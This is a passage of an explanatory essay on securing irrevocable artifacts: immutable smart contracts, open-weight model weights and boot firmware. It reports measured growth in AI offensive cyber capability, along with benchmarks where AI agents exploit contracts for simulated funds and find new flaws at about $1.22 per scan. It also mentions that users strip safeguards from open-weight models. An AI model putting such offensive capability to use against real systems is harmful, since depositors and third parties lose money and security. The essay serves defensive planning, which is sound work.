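# Defending Artifacts That Cannot Be Recalled Against Attackers That Keep Improving

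## What it means that a released thing cannot be recalled

A company that runs software on its own computers can repair it for every user at once. On March 4, 2026, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, received a report of a critical flaw in its service. According to GitHub's *Securing the git push pipeline*, its engineers had found the cause by 5:45 p.m. and had a fix running on the website at 7:00 p.m. Users of the site had nothing to install. This kind of repair isn't possible for a program on a blockchain, an AI model that strangers have already downloaded, or an electricity meter that has lost contact with its supplier.

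An irrevocable artifact is one that its maker cannot fully withdraw or cannot change in every copy. Whoever releases one has to decide most of its defence beforehand, while attackers keep improving for as long as it exists.

### Contracts, weights and firmware

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together without a central operator. A smart contract is a program stored on such a ledger that holds and moves assets by its own rules. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a beginner's guide on the Ethereum blockchain's public website, compares it to a vending machine, which releases a snack once the buyer has paid the right amount, without a shopkeeper. The guide also describes a contract that holds money for a child and blocks all withdrawals before a set date. Every computer in the network runs the same code and must reach the same result, and the system has no ordinary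 command for overwriting a contract after it is deployed. The developers' version of *Introduction to smart contracts* explains that, by default, nobody can delete a contract either and that interactions with it are irreversible, which means that a thief's withdrawal cannot be reversed.

Developers who want to change a contract later must plan for it, typically by putting a fixed contract in front that forwards requests to a replaceable one. An immutable contract is one whose code nobody can change, including its developers. Once a contract becomes immutable, "no one can reclaim control", as the US appeals judge Don Willett wrote in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of contracts that pool and shuffle many users' deposits so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. Its developers gave up their control in 2020, in a public ceremony with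 more than 1,100 participants, and at least twenty contracts became immutable.

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns an input into an answer. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can make the model open-weight by publishing them, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". A developer cannot recall published weights because they are a file, and a copied file works without any link to its source.

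In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model named WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had skipped a required toxicity test. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. At least a year later, Ollama's public model library still offered a compressed 141-billion-parameter version as a 52-gigabyte download, on the page *wizardlm2:8x22b-q2_K*.

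A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit query rates, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over each downloaded copy. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer also can no longer trace a particular misuse to its source, so it may never learn that something has gone wrong.

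Firmware is the software built into a device that makes its hardware work. In a smart meter it records consumption, runs the display and sends readings to the supplier. Most firmware sits in rewritable memory, so the maker can replace it. The new version normally carries a digital signature so the device can check where it came from. The Canadian utility BC Hydro fixed communication faults in newly installed meters with firmware updates, according to *Smart meters replacement benchmark study* (2025), a survey by the consultancy Blunomy for three Australian network operators.

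The rewritable part sits on top of a smaller part that cannot be changed after manufacture. This is the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, iPhones and iPads trust this code implicitly, and it contains a key for checking the software that starts next. All later checks depend on this code.

Irrevocability is often deliberate. If a smart contract's developers cannot alter it, depositors do not have to trust them. A device needs some code that no intruder can rewrite, so that it has a reliable basis for checking the rest. Open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and audit it independently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* acknowledges these benefits, though it argues against open release of the most capable systems. A maker who keeps a way to change the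 artifact gives up some of these benefits, and an attacker may steal the means of changing it.

### Three ways a repair can fail

**Nobody has the power to make the change.** This is true of immutable contracts and boot ROM. According to *CWE-1310*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, flaws in ROM code "can never be fixed" in systems already in use. Chip designers can reduce the problem slightly by letting the chip load corrections at start-up, or by including fuses that someone can set once after manufacture, though fuses leave room for only a few small corrections. Some of the code that checks whether a correction is genuine will always be impossible to fix.

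According to MITRE's *TID-220*, researchers found a flaw in the boot ROM of the Nintendo Switch's processor that let an attacker run unauthorised firmware, and the manufacturer could correct it only in newly made consoles. In 2026 researchers reported another boot ROM flaw, in two generations of Apple's phone chips. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, no operating system update can fully correct it, but an attacker needs the device in hand. A flaw that can't be fixed can still be tolerable if it is hard enough to exploit.

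Nobody can undo what an immutable contract has done, with one famous exception. In June 2016 an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. The community could not edit the contract, so it changed the ledger the contract ran on. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85% of miners, who at that time added entries to the ledger, were working on the altered version. The change moved about 12 million units of Ethereum's currency into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. Those who rejected the change kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, which is now worth far less than 1% of Ethereum, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026).

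The rescue is a poor precedent for anyone planning a release. All of Ethereum was worth only about $1.5 billion then, and the theft was large enough to destabilise the whole system. Developers of an ordinary contract cannot expect a network to rewrite its history for them.

**Someone can change the released thing, but the change does not reach every copy.** The flaw that GitHub fixed on its website in little more than an hour also affected GitHub Enterprise Server, which organisations install on their own machines. GitHub prepared patches for all supported releases but could not install them for these customers. Eight weeks after the original report, Wiz, the security firm that found the flaw, still counted 88% of those installations as vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *88% of self-hosted GitHub servers exposed to RCE, researchers warn (CVE-2026-3854)* (2026).

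With devices, the obstacle may be physical. *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) reports about 40 million smart meters, of which 3.1 million were operating in "traditional mode". *Smart metering policy framework post 2025*, a policy paper from the British energy department (DESNZ), explains that suppliers cannot read these meters remotely, so someone has to read them in person. Most of them presumably cannot receive new firmware either until someone restores the connection. The number could rise because the 2G and 3G mobile networks that connect many meters will close by the end of 2033, although the government is requiring suppliers to take all reasonable steps to replace the affected equipment first.

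**Other people hold the copies and may refuse an update.** A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its open-weight model can publish a better version and ask everyone to switch, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it "cannot guarantee that updates will be adopted". Websites that host models can take down the old version, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Licences give weak protection too. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

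People who refuse a recall are not necessarily malicious. A laboratory may keep an old model so that others can reproduce its results, and the people who stayed with Ethereum Classic did so openly.

The remedy depends on which of these obstacles applies. Better delivery of updates helps with neglected servers and silent meters. It doesn't help with an immutable contract, whose users can only move their money elsewhere, or with a person who prefers the old model because it is more dangerous. A single device may also have several obstacles. A phone, for example, has a boot ROM that nobody can rewrite and software that its owner may decline to update.

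### A defence fixed on release day

An ordinary software company defends its product continuously, repairing the damage when an attack succeeds. The maker of an artifact that cannot be recalled must do most of its defensive work before release, while attackers can try again every year with the tools available then.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p*₁ be the chance that attackers break the artifact in its first year, *p*₂ the chance that they break it in the second year if it survived the first, and so on. The chance that it survives *n* years is then

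(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If an artifact's chance of failing stays at 2% a year, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing within twenty years. If the yearly chance instead starts at 2% and doubles every five years because attackers improve, reaching 16% in the last five, the chance of failing within twenty years rises to about 80%. These figures are invented, and real attackers do not improve on a schedule. But a test on release day would give the same result in both cases, because the artifacts are identical on that day.

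Smart meters typically have a design life of 10 to 20 years. In the Australian state of Victoria, network operators installed the first generation between 2009 and 2014, and those meters will be 17 to 21 years old by the end of the 2026–2031 regulatory period, according to Blunomy. Their designers would have had to anticipate attackers using AI to take firmware apart and search it for weaknesses. Underhill (2026), in *Why Embedded Device Security Requires a Lifecycle Approach*, warns that people have assumed some old software is secure merely because it is old. A decade without reported breaches is evidence of strength if attackers with good tools were trying throughout, but it is much weaker evidence when a new kind of tool has just appeared.

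Smart contracts face the same problem over a shorter period. EVMbench tests AI models on flaws that human auditors had already documented. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* reports that, while the test was being developed, the best models went from exploiting under 20% of the critical, fund-draining bugs to over 70%. Defenders can use the same models, but if a contract is immutable, they can act on what they find only before release. Improvements in the models after that mostly help attackers.

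Attackers can also rehearse their attacks. Anyone can read the code of a contract on a public blockchain, or buy a meter or a phone and study it at home. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can test one method after another on a private machine, and the developer sees none of the failures.

For weights, attackers gain both better methods of stripping out safeguards and better equipment to use around the model. A user can combine an old model with newer ones, or connect it to software tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. But the weights themselves do not improve, and an old model adds little danger once more capable ones are freely available. The risk to a contract holding a lot of money does not shrink in this way. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every action before an open-weight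 release more important. The same is true of actions taken before releasing a contract or boot ROM.

### Victims and instruments

Contracts and firmware are mainly the targets of attack. If a thief empties a contract, its depositors lose their savings. If an intruder takes over a meter, the household may lose its privacy or, where the meter has a remote switch, its power. By contrast, attackers mainly use model weights as a tool against third parties, such as the target of a cyberattack, who may never have heard of the model. Stripping a model's safeguards usually does its developer no direct harm.

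The difference determines whether the holder of a copy wants the flaw fixed. A depositor or a meter's owner does, and will generally accept a working repair that reaches them, whereas a malicious user of an open-weight model wants the flaw to stay. Partial success also does much less to stop that user. Updating half of all vulnerable meters makes half of the households safer, but if half of the people who downloaded a dangerous model delete it, the attackers among the other half still have it, and any one of them can pass on an altered copy.

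Part of the defence against misused weights must therefore come from outside the artifact, from the people and institutions that a misuser would target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of DNA synthesis companies screening customers' orders and organisations preparing their response to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also reports little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI. A developer that counts on these measures when it publishes a model does not run them and cannot measure how well they work.

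The division has exceptions. Attackers have hijacked large numbers of routers and cameras to flood other people's websites with traffic. Businesses that build an open-weight model into their products inherit its flaws and can become victims themselves. Tornado Cash is the clearest case of a contract used as an instrument. It worked as designed, both for people who wanted privacy and for North Korean hackers laundering stolen money. Nobody could alter the contracts, so the US Treasury tried to stop the abuse by forbidding people to deal with them. In 2024, Willett and his fellow judges held that immutable contracts were not property that the Treasury could block. Anyone planning a release should ask which role the artifact would play in the worst case, whatever family it belongs to.

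| | Smart contract | Open-weight model | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The code, unless the authors planned for changes | The original weights in every copy already downloaded, as far as the developer is concerned | The boot ROM for good; the rest until an update arrives |
| Who can change it | Nobody, if it is immutable; otherwise whoever holds that power under its rules | Each holder, for their own copy only | The maker, on devices it can reach; nobody, for the boot ROM |
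| Who is harmed | Mainly the people whose assets it holds | Mainly third parties | Mainly the device's owner and those who depend on it |
| How long it lives | As long as its blockchain runs | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Typically 10 to 20 years for a smart meter; decades for some industrial equipment |

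## Estimating how strong attackers will become

The survival calculations in the previous section used an invented rate of improvement. Researchers have now measured real rates, at least for AI systems, and a designer can use them to estimate roughly how strong an artifact's attackers will be in its third year. Nobody can estimate their strength in its fifteenth year this way, but a designer can still decide how to plan for them.

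### Measuring skill in hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a model's hacking skill by how long the same work would take a person. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system, for instance by attacking a website or reverse-engineering a program. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds with a chosen probability, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

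In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was unclear whether they marked a one-off jump or a faster trend.

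AISI could not measure the size of the jump because its test had become too easy. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task. This limit keeps old and new models comparable but understates what an attacker willing to use more tokens could get from them. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

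The rate looks fairly solid. Leaving any one model out of the data keeps the 4.7-month doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that applies the same idea to software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An earlier independent analysis, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found a doubling about every 5 months.

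These studies agree much less about how good the models are at a given moment. In the earlier analysis, the best models of its time, including OpenAI's o3, succeeded half the time on 6-minute tasks. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6, released ten months after o3, succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. That thirty-fold difference is nearly five doublings, which should have taken two years at the rate either study found. Part of the difference must come from the choice of tasks and how they were timed. A designer can therefore trust the speed of the trend more than any estimate of how many hours of work attackers can now do.

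AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break through step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test, so members of the public would not get the same help.

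These models still cannot break some targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in various targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI also warns that its test ranges lack the active defenders who protect a real company's network. This caveat matters less for artifacts that their makers cannot recall, because attackers can study a copy undisturbed.

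### Open-weight models follow within months

The strongest models are closed (their weights are not public), so a criminal who wants to work unobserved has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In July 2026 AISI estimated the wait at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

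AISI got this figure by matching each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of 4 months. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of 7 months. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges and because a model may stall on one through poor planning rather than poor hacking. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The result covers only hacking.

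Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, but that model did not get as far.

Later estimates are similar. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, using its own index of hacking benchmarks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI revisited the question in December and concluded that the gap had "broadly held" (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges. A few months earlier, the US testing centre CAISI (2026) and AISI had placed its predecessor, Kimi K3, well below the frontier.

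*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on a simulated company network with ordinary protections, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. The match is approximate, and ten attempts per model are too few to rule out a modest difference. Neither model solved Zero Energy in 12 attempts. AISI expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

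If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a roughly two- to three-fold difference in time horizon. That lag may be useful to defenders who can still change something. The developers of an immutable contract can use it only to warn their users, and it is very short compared with a meter's fifteen-year life.

Open-weight models also threaten artifacts that do receive updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so copies of a device that never get the fix may be in more danger than they were before it was published.

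### What an attack on a contract costs and earns

With smart contracts, researchers can measure attackers' strength in money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by Anthropic and the training organisation MATS, collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In their test, SCONE-bench, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps by itself) receives a contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain from a chosen moment, so no real money moves. The agent has an hour to write a program that takes the contract's money, and it passes if it ends with more currency than it started with.

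Ten models together broke 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. But many of the original attacks were public before the models were trained, so the models may have reproduced them from their training data. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke 19 of these, or about 56%, taking up to $4.6 million.

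Two flaws account for 92% of that money, so the study's reported doubling of simulated takings every 1.3 months is a poor basis for a forecast. A couple of rich contracts can produce most of such growth. The share of contracts that the models could break is better evidence, and it rose from 2% to 56% in a year.

The researchers also tested the models on contracts with no known flaws. From more than nine million that developers had deployed on one blockchain over six months, they selected 2,849 that had public source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 in available funds. In a simulated copy, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. Running GPT-5 once on all the selected contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

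The profit was small, at about $109 per flaw. But the average scan cost $1.22 and brought in $1.30, even though 2,847 of the 2,849 scans found nothing. An attacker who can break even this way has no reason to choose targets carefully. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall further, because the number of tokens needed for a successful attack dropped by about 22% with each new generation of Claude models. Four days after the agent discovered one of the two flaws, while the researchers were looking for someone to warn, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

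The money an attack produced depended mainly on how much the contract held. None of the measures of contract complexity that the researchers tried correlated meaningfully with the money produced.

EVMbench tests three skills separately. In "detect" mode, an agent reads a contract's code and reports flaws, which graders compare with the flaws human auditors found. In "patch" mode, it must remove a flaw without breaking what the contract is supposed to do. In "exploit" mode, it must steal the funds on a private test blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that the set contains 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, and that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% in exploit mode. GPT-5, which is about six months older, scored 33.3%.

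Agents did worse at the two defensive tasks. The best detection score was 45.6%, and many flaws were too hard for them to repair. OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stopped looking after finding one problem. Unlike an attacker, who needs only one, an auditor has to find them all.

Two groups soon criticised the test. One of them, the contract auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026), pointed out that most of the flaws came from public audits of 2024 and 2025, which the models had probably seen in training. It then examined only the newest part of the set and concluded that at least four flaws listed as severe could not be exploited. In two of these, the supposed theft relied on an arithmetic error that the programming language blocks automatically.

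Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, testing 26 combinations of models, settings and surrounding software. The ranking of the models changed from one task to the next, and the best detection score, 47.5%, was close to the original one. They then collected 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model tested. Agents detected up to 65% of the flaws involved. But when five agents each tried all 22 cases, none of the 110 attempts achieved a profitable theft from start to finish.

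That zero is hard to reconcile with the results of Xiao and colleagues, whose agents robbed more than half of the contracts that were new to them. The test conditions explain part of the difference. SCONE-bench gave its agents details about the contract and a million units of currency to start with, and counted the best of eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made their agents gather the data from the blockchain and prepare the funds themselves. A real attacker has to do this too, but a skilled person could do it for the agent. In EVMbench's experiments, hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%, which shows how much a human can add.

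The zero is also old for this field, since Peng and colleagues finished their experiments on March 8, 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. According to SecurityWeek, GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. ExploitBench uses flaws in a browser's code, so the result doesn't transfer directly to contracts, but the benchmark does test the step at which the earlier agents failed. Developers deciding today whether to make a contract immutable should not assume that attackers who find a flaw will be unable to use it.

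### Cryptanalysis moves in jumps

Cryptanalysis is the search for mathematical weaknesses in the methods that keep data secret and prove where a message came from. All three kinds of artifact depend on these methods, for example to sign firmware updates. A break in a widely used algorithm affects everything built on it at once, whereas an ordinary bug affects only the products that contain it.

Designers have long known that a sufficiently large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster, would break the RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography that protects much of the internet. No such machine exists, and one could be years away. Governments plan for it by setting deadlines instead of predicting when it will arrive. In June 2026 a US executive order required organisations to protect their most important systems with quantum-resistant ("post-quantum")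 methods by 2030 for exchanging keys and by 2031 for digital signatures. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A meter installed today with a design life of 20 years is meant to stay in use past all of these deadlines.

Attacks discovered by AI added further uncertainty in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found two new attacks, working largely by itself and at a cost of about $100,000 each, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. One was on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. The other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Researchers study such versions to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Anthropic reported that the model made the best previous attack on the weakened version 200 to 800 times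 faster. Neither result affected a system in use.

Even so, the HAWK result shows that security can shrink abruptly. Cryptographers measure a method's strength in bits, each of which doubles the attacker's work. The new attack roughly halved HAWK's bits, according to *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary. An attack that cuts a method from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. No one could have predicted such a drop by extrapolating from steady improvement. The remaining work may still be too much for any attacker, but a designer who had relied on the original margin would have lost nearly all of it in one day.

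In late November and early December, Anthropic published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms that organisations plan to adopt, including ML-KEM. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, but they lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics involved. US agencies left the post-quantum standards unchanged.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a separate discovery. Their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses "have always existed", pose no immediate threat and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Nobody has disclosed which algorithms are involved or whether the flaws break them or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).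 Security experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to move to the post-quantum standards quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

A company can change the signature algorithm on its own servers, but a boot ROM that supports only one will use it for as long as the device runs. Newer algorithms have also lost a little of their security margin, so choosing the right one at the factory does not guarantee that it will stay secure for the life of the device.

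### Extending the trend over an artifact's life

If attackers' time horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *T* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, they would grow about 200-fold in three years (36 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 7.7 doublings). At AISI's older estimate of 8 months, they would grow about 23-fold (4.5 doublings). The table applies both rates to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon.

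| Time from release | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 200-fold: tasks of about 54 hours | 23-fold: tasks of about 6 hours |
| 5 years | 7,000-fold: about 1,900 hours | 180-fold: about 48 hours |
| 15 years | 340-billion-fold: about 10 million years | 6-million-fold: about 180 years |

The last row is not credible. At the faster rate, fifteen years contain 38 doublings, which produces a meaningless figure: a task that would take an expert ten million years. The gap between the two estimates also grows from a factor of nine after three years to a factor of 57,000 after fifteen, although AISI made them only three months apart. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

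Even the first row needs caution. At the slower rate, models would have reached six-hour tasks in September 2028, but Mythos Preview was already solving every task of eight hours or more in the spring of 2026. The forecast was more than two years too late, so defenders who relied on it would have underestimated attackers.

The table also does not give the yearly chance of a break, *p* in the earlier formula. A 200-fold longer time horizon does not make a break 200 times as likely, because the chance also depends on the contract's flaws. A stronger attacker gains nothing if there are none, and attackers in the first year are already strong enough to exploit a flaw that an expert would find in ten minutes.

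But this limit on what skill can achieve makes long-range planning easier. An artifact that never changes contains a fixed set of flaws. Suppose an expert would need a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, to find and exploit the best hidden one. Starting from 16 minutes, attackers need about 13 doublings to reach that level, which takes five years at the faster rate and less than nine at the slower one. Even if progress slowed to one doubling every 14 months, they would reach it within fifteen years. The designer of a 15-year meter can therefore use the same plan whichever estimate is right.

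The choice of estimate does matter for an artifact with a short life. For example, a contract might hold money for three years and have a flaw that would take an expert a week to find. Attackers will be able to find the flaw within those three years only if the faster trend holds. Given the slower forecast's record, the contract's developers would be unwise to rely on it.

Progress could also stall. A flaw that takes a year to find may require an insight that a model can't gain from any number of shorter tasks, and AISI bases its time horizons on tasks of at most 12 hours. This is a reasonable objection to treating the curve as a prediction, but a weaker one to using it for planning. Preparing for strong attackers who never appear wastes some money, but a maker who wrongly expects a stall cannot go back and repair the artifact.

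The designer of a long-lived artifact should plan as if attackers will find every reachable flaw, meaning every flaw they can get at with the access they are likely to have. All flaws in a smart contract's public functions are reachable because anyone on the internet can call those functions, and a scan costs $1.22, so being one of millions does not protect a contract. Some boot ROM flaws are reachable only by someone holding the device. Better AI makes such a flaw easier to find but does not give an attacker access to a meter in a locked cupboard. Limits on access, and on how much a single successful attack can take, therefore keep more of their value over fifteen years than a flaw's obscurity does.

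## Checking code that will never be changed

If attackers will eventually find every flaw they can reach, the developers of an immutable contract or a boot ROM have to find and fix those flaws before the code becomes permanent. Each check misses some kinds of flaw, so a careful team uses several and limits the damage a missed flaw can do.

### Less code, and a written list of guarantees

The easiest step is to remove code. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) found that larger contracts written by AI coding tools tended to have more flaws. The evidence is modest, because the study counted flaws with a scanner that detects known patterns and misses complex flaws. If smaller code has fewer flaws, reviewers are also more likely to catch them all. With a 90% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the others, they would catch every flaw 59% of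 the time if the code had five, but only 0.5% of the time if it had fifty.

Moving a feature into a second contract doesn't count as removing it, because the first contract then depends on the second and someone has to check both.

Next, the team writes a specification, a list of what the code must guarantee. A contract that holds deposits might have to guarantee that nobody can withdraw more than their balance, that only the owner of a balance can move it, and that depositors can always get their money out. Without this list, a reviewer can spot code that looks wrong in general but can't tell whether unusual behaviour is intended.

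### Tests and audits

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the specification. Fuzzing automates this by generating millions of inputs. Both are good at finding crashes and broken arithmetic, but they check only the inputs they try. Some tools instead treat the inputs as unknowns and examine many cases at once. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), tools of this kind handle loops incompletely, so they can miss a flaw that appears only after many repetitions.

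In an audit, outside experts read the code and look for mistakes that the developers did not think to test for. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) covers 135 security incidents in blockchain finance, of which 68 hit projects with a known earlier audit. In 46 of the 68, the attacker exploited something outside the scope of every public audit, and these cases accounted for 94.4% of the money lost. In another 20, the attacker exploited a part that auditors had examined. The dataset contains only incidents, so it can't show how many thefts audits prevented.

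An immutable contract avoids one cause of this gap, because its code can't drift from the version the auditors read, as long as the developers deploy exactly that version. But an audit of the contract doesn't cover whatever surrounds it. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) reports that earlier studies of bridges, which move assets between blockchains, traced the largest losses to compromised keys and signatures rather than errors in the contracts' logic.

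### Proving a property for every case

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code has a certain property for all inputs and sequences of transactions. For example, the developers of a simple contract that lets people deposit money, transfer it to each other and withdraw it might want to prove that total withdrawals never exceed total deposits.

Let *D* be the total deposited so far, *W* the total withdrawn, and *b*₁, *b*₂, … the users' recorded balances. It is easiest to prove a slightly stronger statement:

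*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … = *D* − *W*, and no balance is negative.

At release every number is zero, so the statement is true. After that, only three things can happen:

- A deposit raises one balance and *D* by the same amount, so both sides of the equation rise equally.
- A transfer lowers one balance and raises another by the same amount, so neither side changes. The contract refuses a transfer larger than the sender's balance.
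- A withdrawal lowers one balance and raises *W* by the same amount, so both sides fall equally. The contract refuses a withdrawal larger than the balance.

Each action leaves the statement true if it was true before, so it stays true after any number of actions. The balances are never negative, so their sum can't be negative, and neither can *D* − *W*. If the developers had forgotten to limit withdrawals, the third step of the proof would fail, and they could see from that step where the problem was.

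For real contracts, a program called a proof checker tests every step of a proof. Experts used to spend years writing proofs for large projects, but AI models can now do much of the work. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model's mistakes matter little here because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

A failed proof can expose a flaw in the code. In *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How*, Park describes asking an AI agent to prove that users' actions could never lower the price of a token issued by a savings contract. The agent instead returned a counterexample. Rounding could leave a little money in an otherwise empty contract, and the contract then priced the next deposit as if it were the first. Early reference versions of this common type of contract used the same pricing rule. After Park changed the rule, the agent completed the proof in about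 150 lines.

Park's proof concerns a simplified model of the contract. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, instead verified the code that Ethereum runs, for eight contracts or parts of contracts. One of them, WETH9, dates from 2017 and holds about 2.16 million ether, Ethereum's currency, in exchange for tokens of equal value. Baek proved, under stated conditions, that the balances owed to users never total more than the ether the contract holds, and that an ordinary holder's withdrawal will succeed. AI agents wrote the proofs for all eight in fifteen days, building on months of earlier work, and Baek estimates spending 60 to 75 hours directing them. The one condition still open for WETH9 is that the data stored in the live contract match the proof's starting point, which Baek has not yet checked.

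### How a proven contract can still fail

**The specification may be wrong.** The property proved above also holds for a contract that lets a stranger withdraw someone else's balance, since total withdrawals still don't exceed deposits. It even holds for a contract that refuses all withdrawals. Baek's agents produced two sets of statements with subtler flaws. One set could have matched a withdrawal with the wrong balances, and the other relied on a false assumption about Ethereum's own contracts. Baek corrected both but found no satisfactory way to rule out further errors of this kind.

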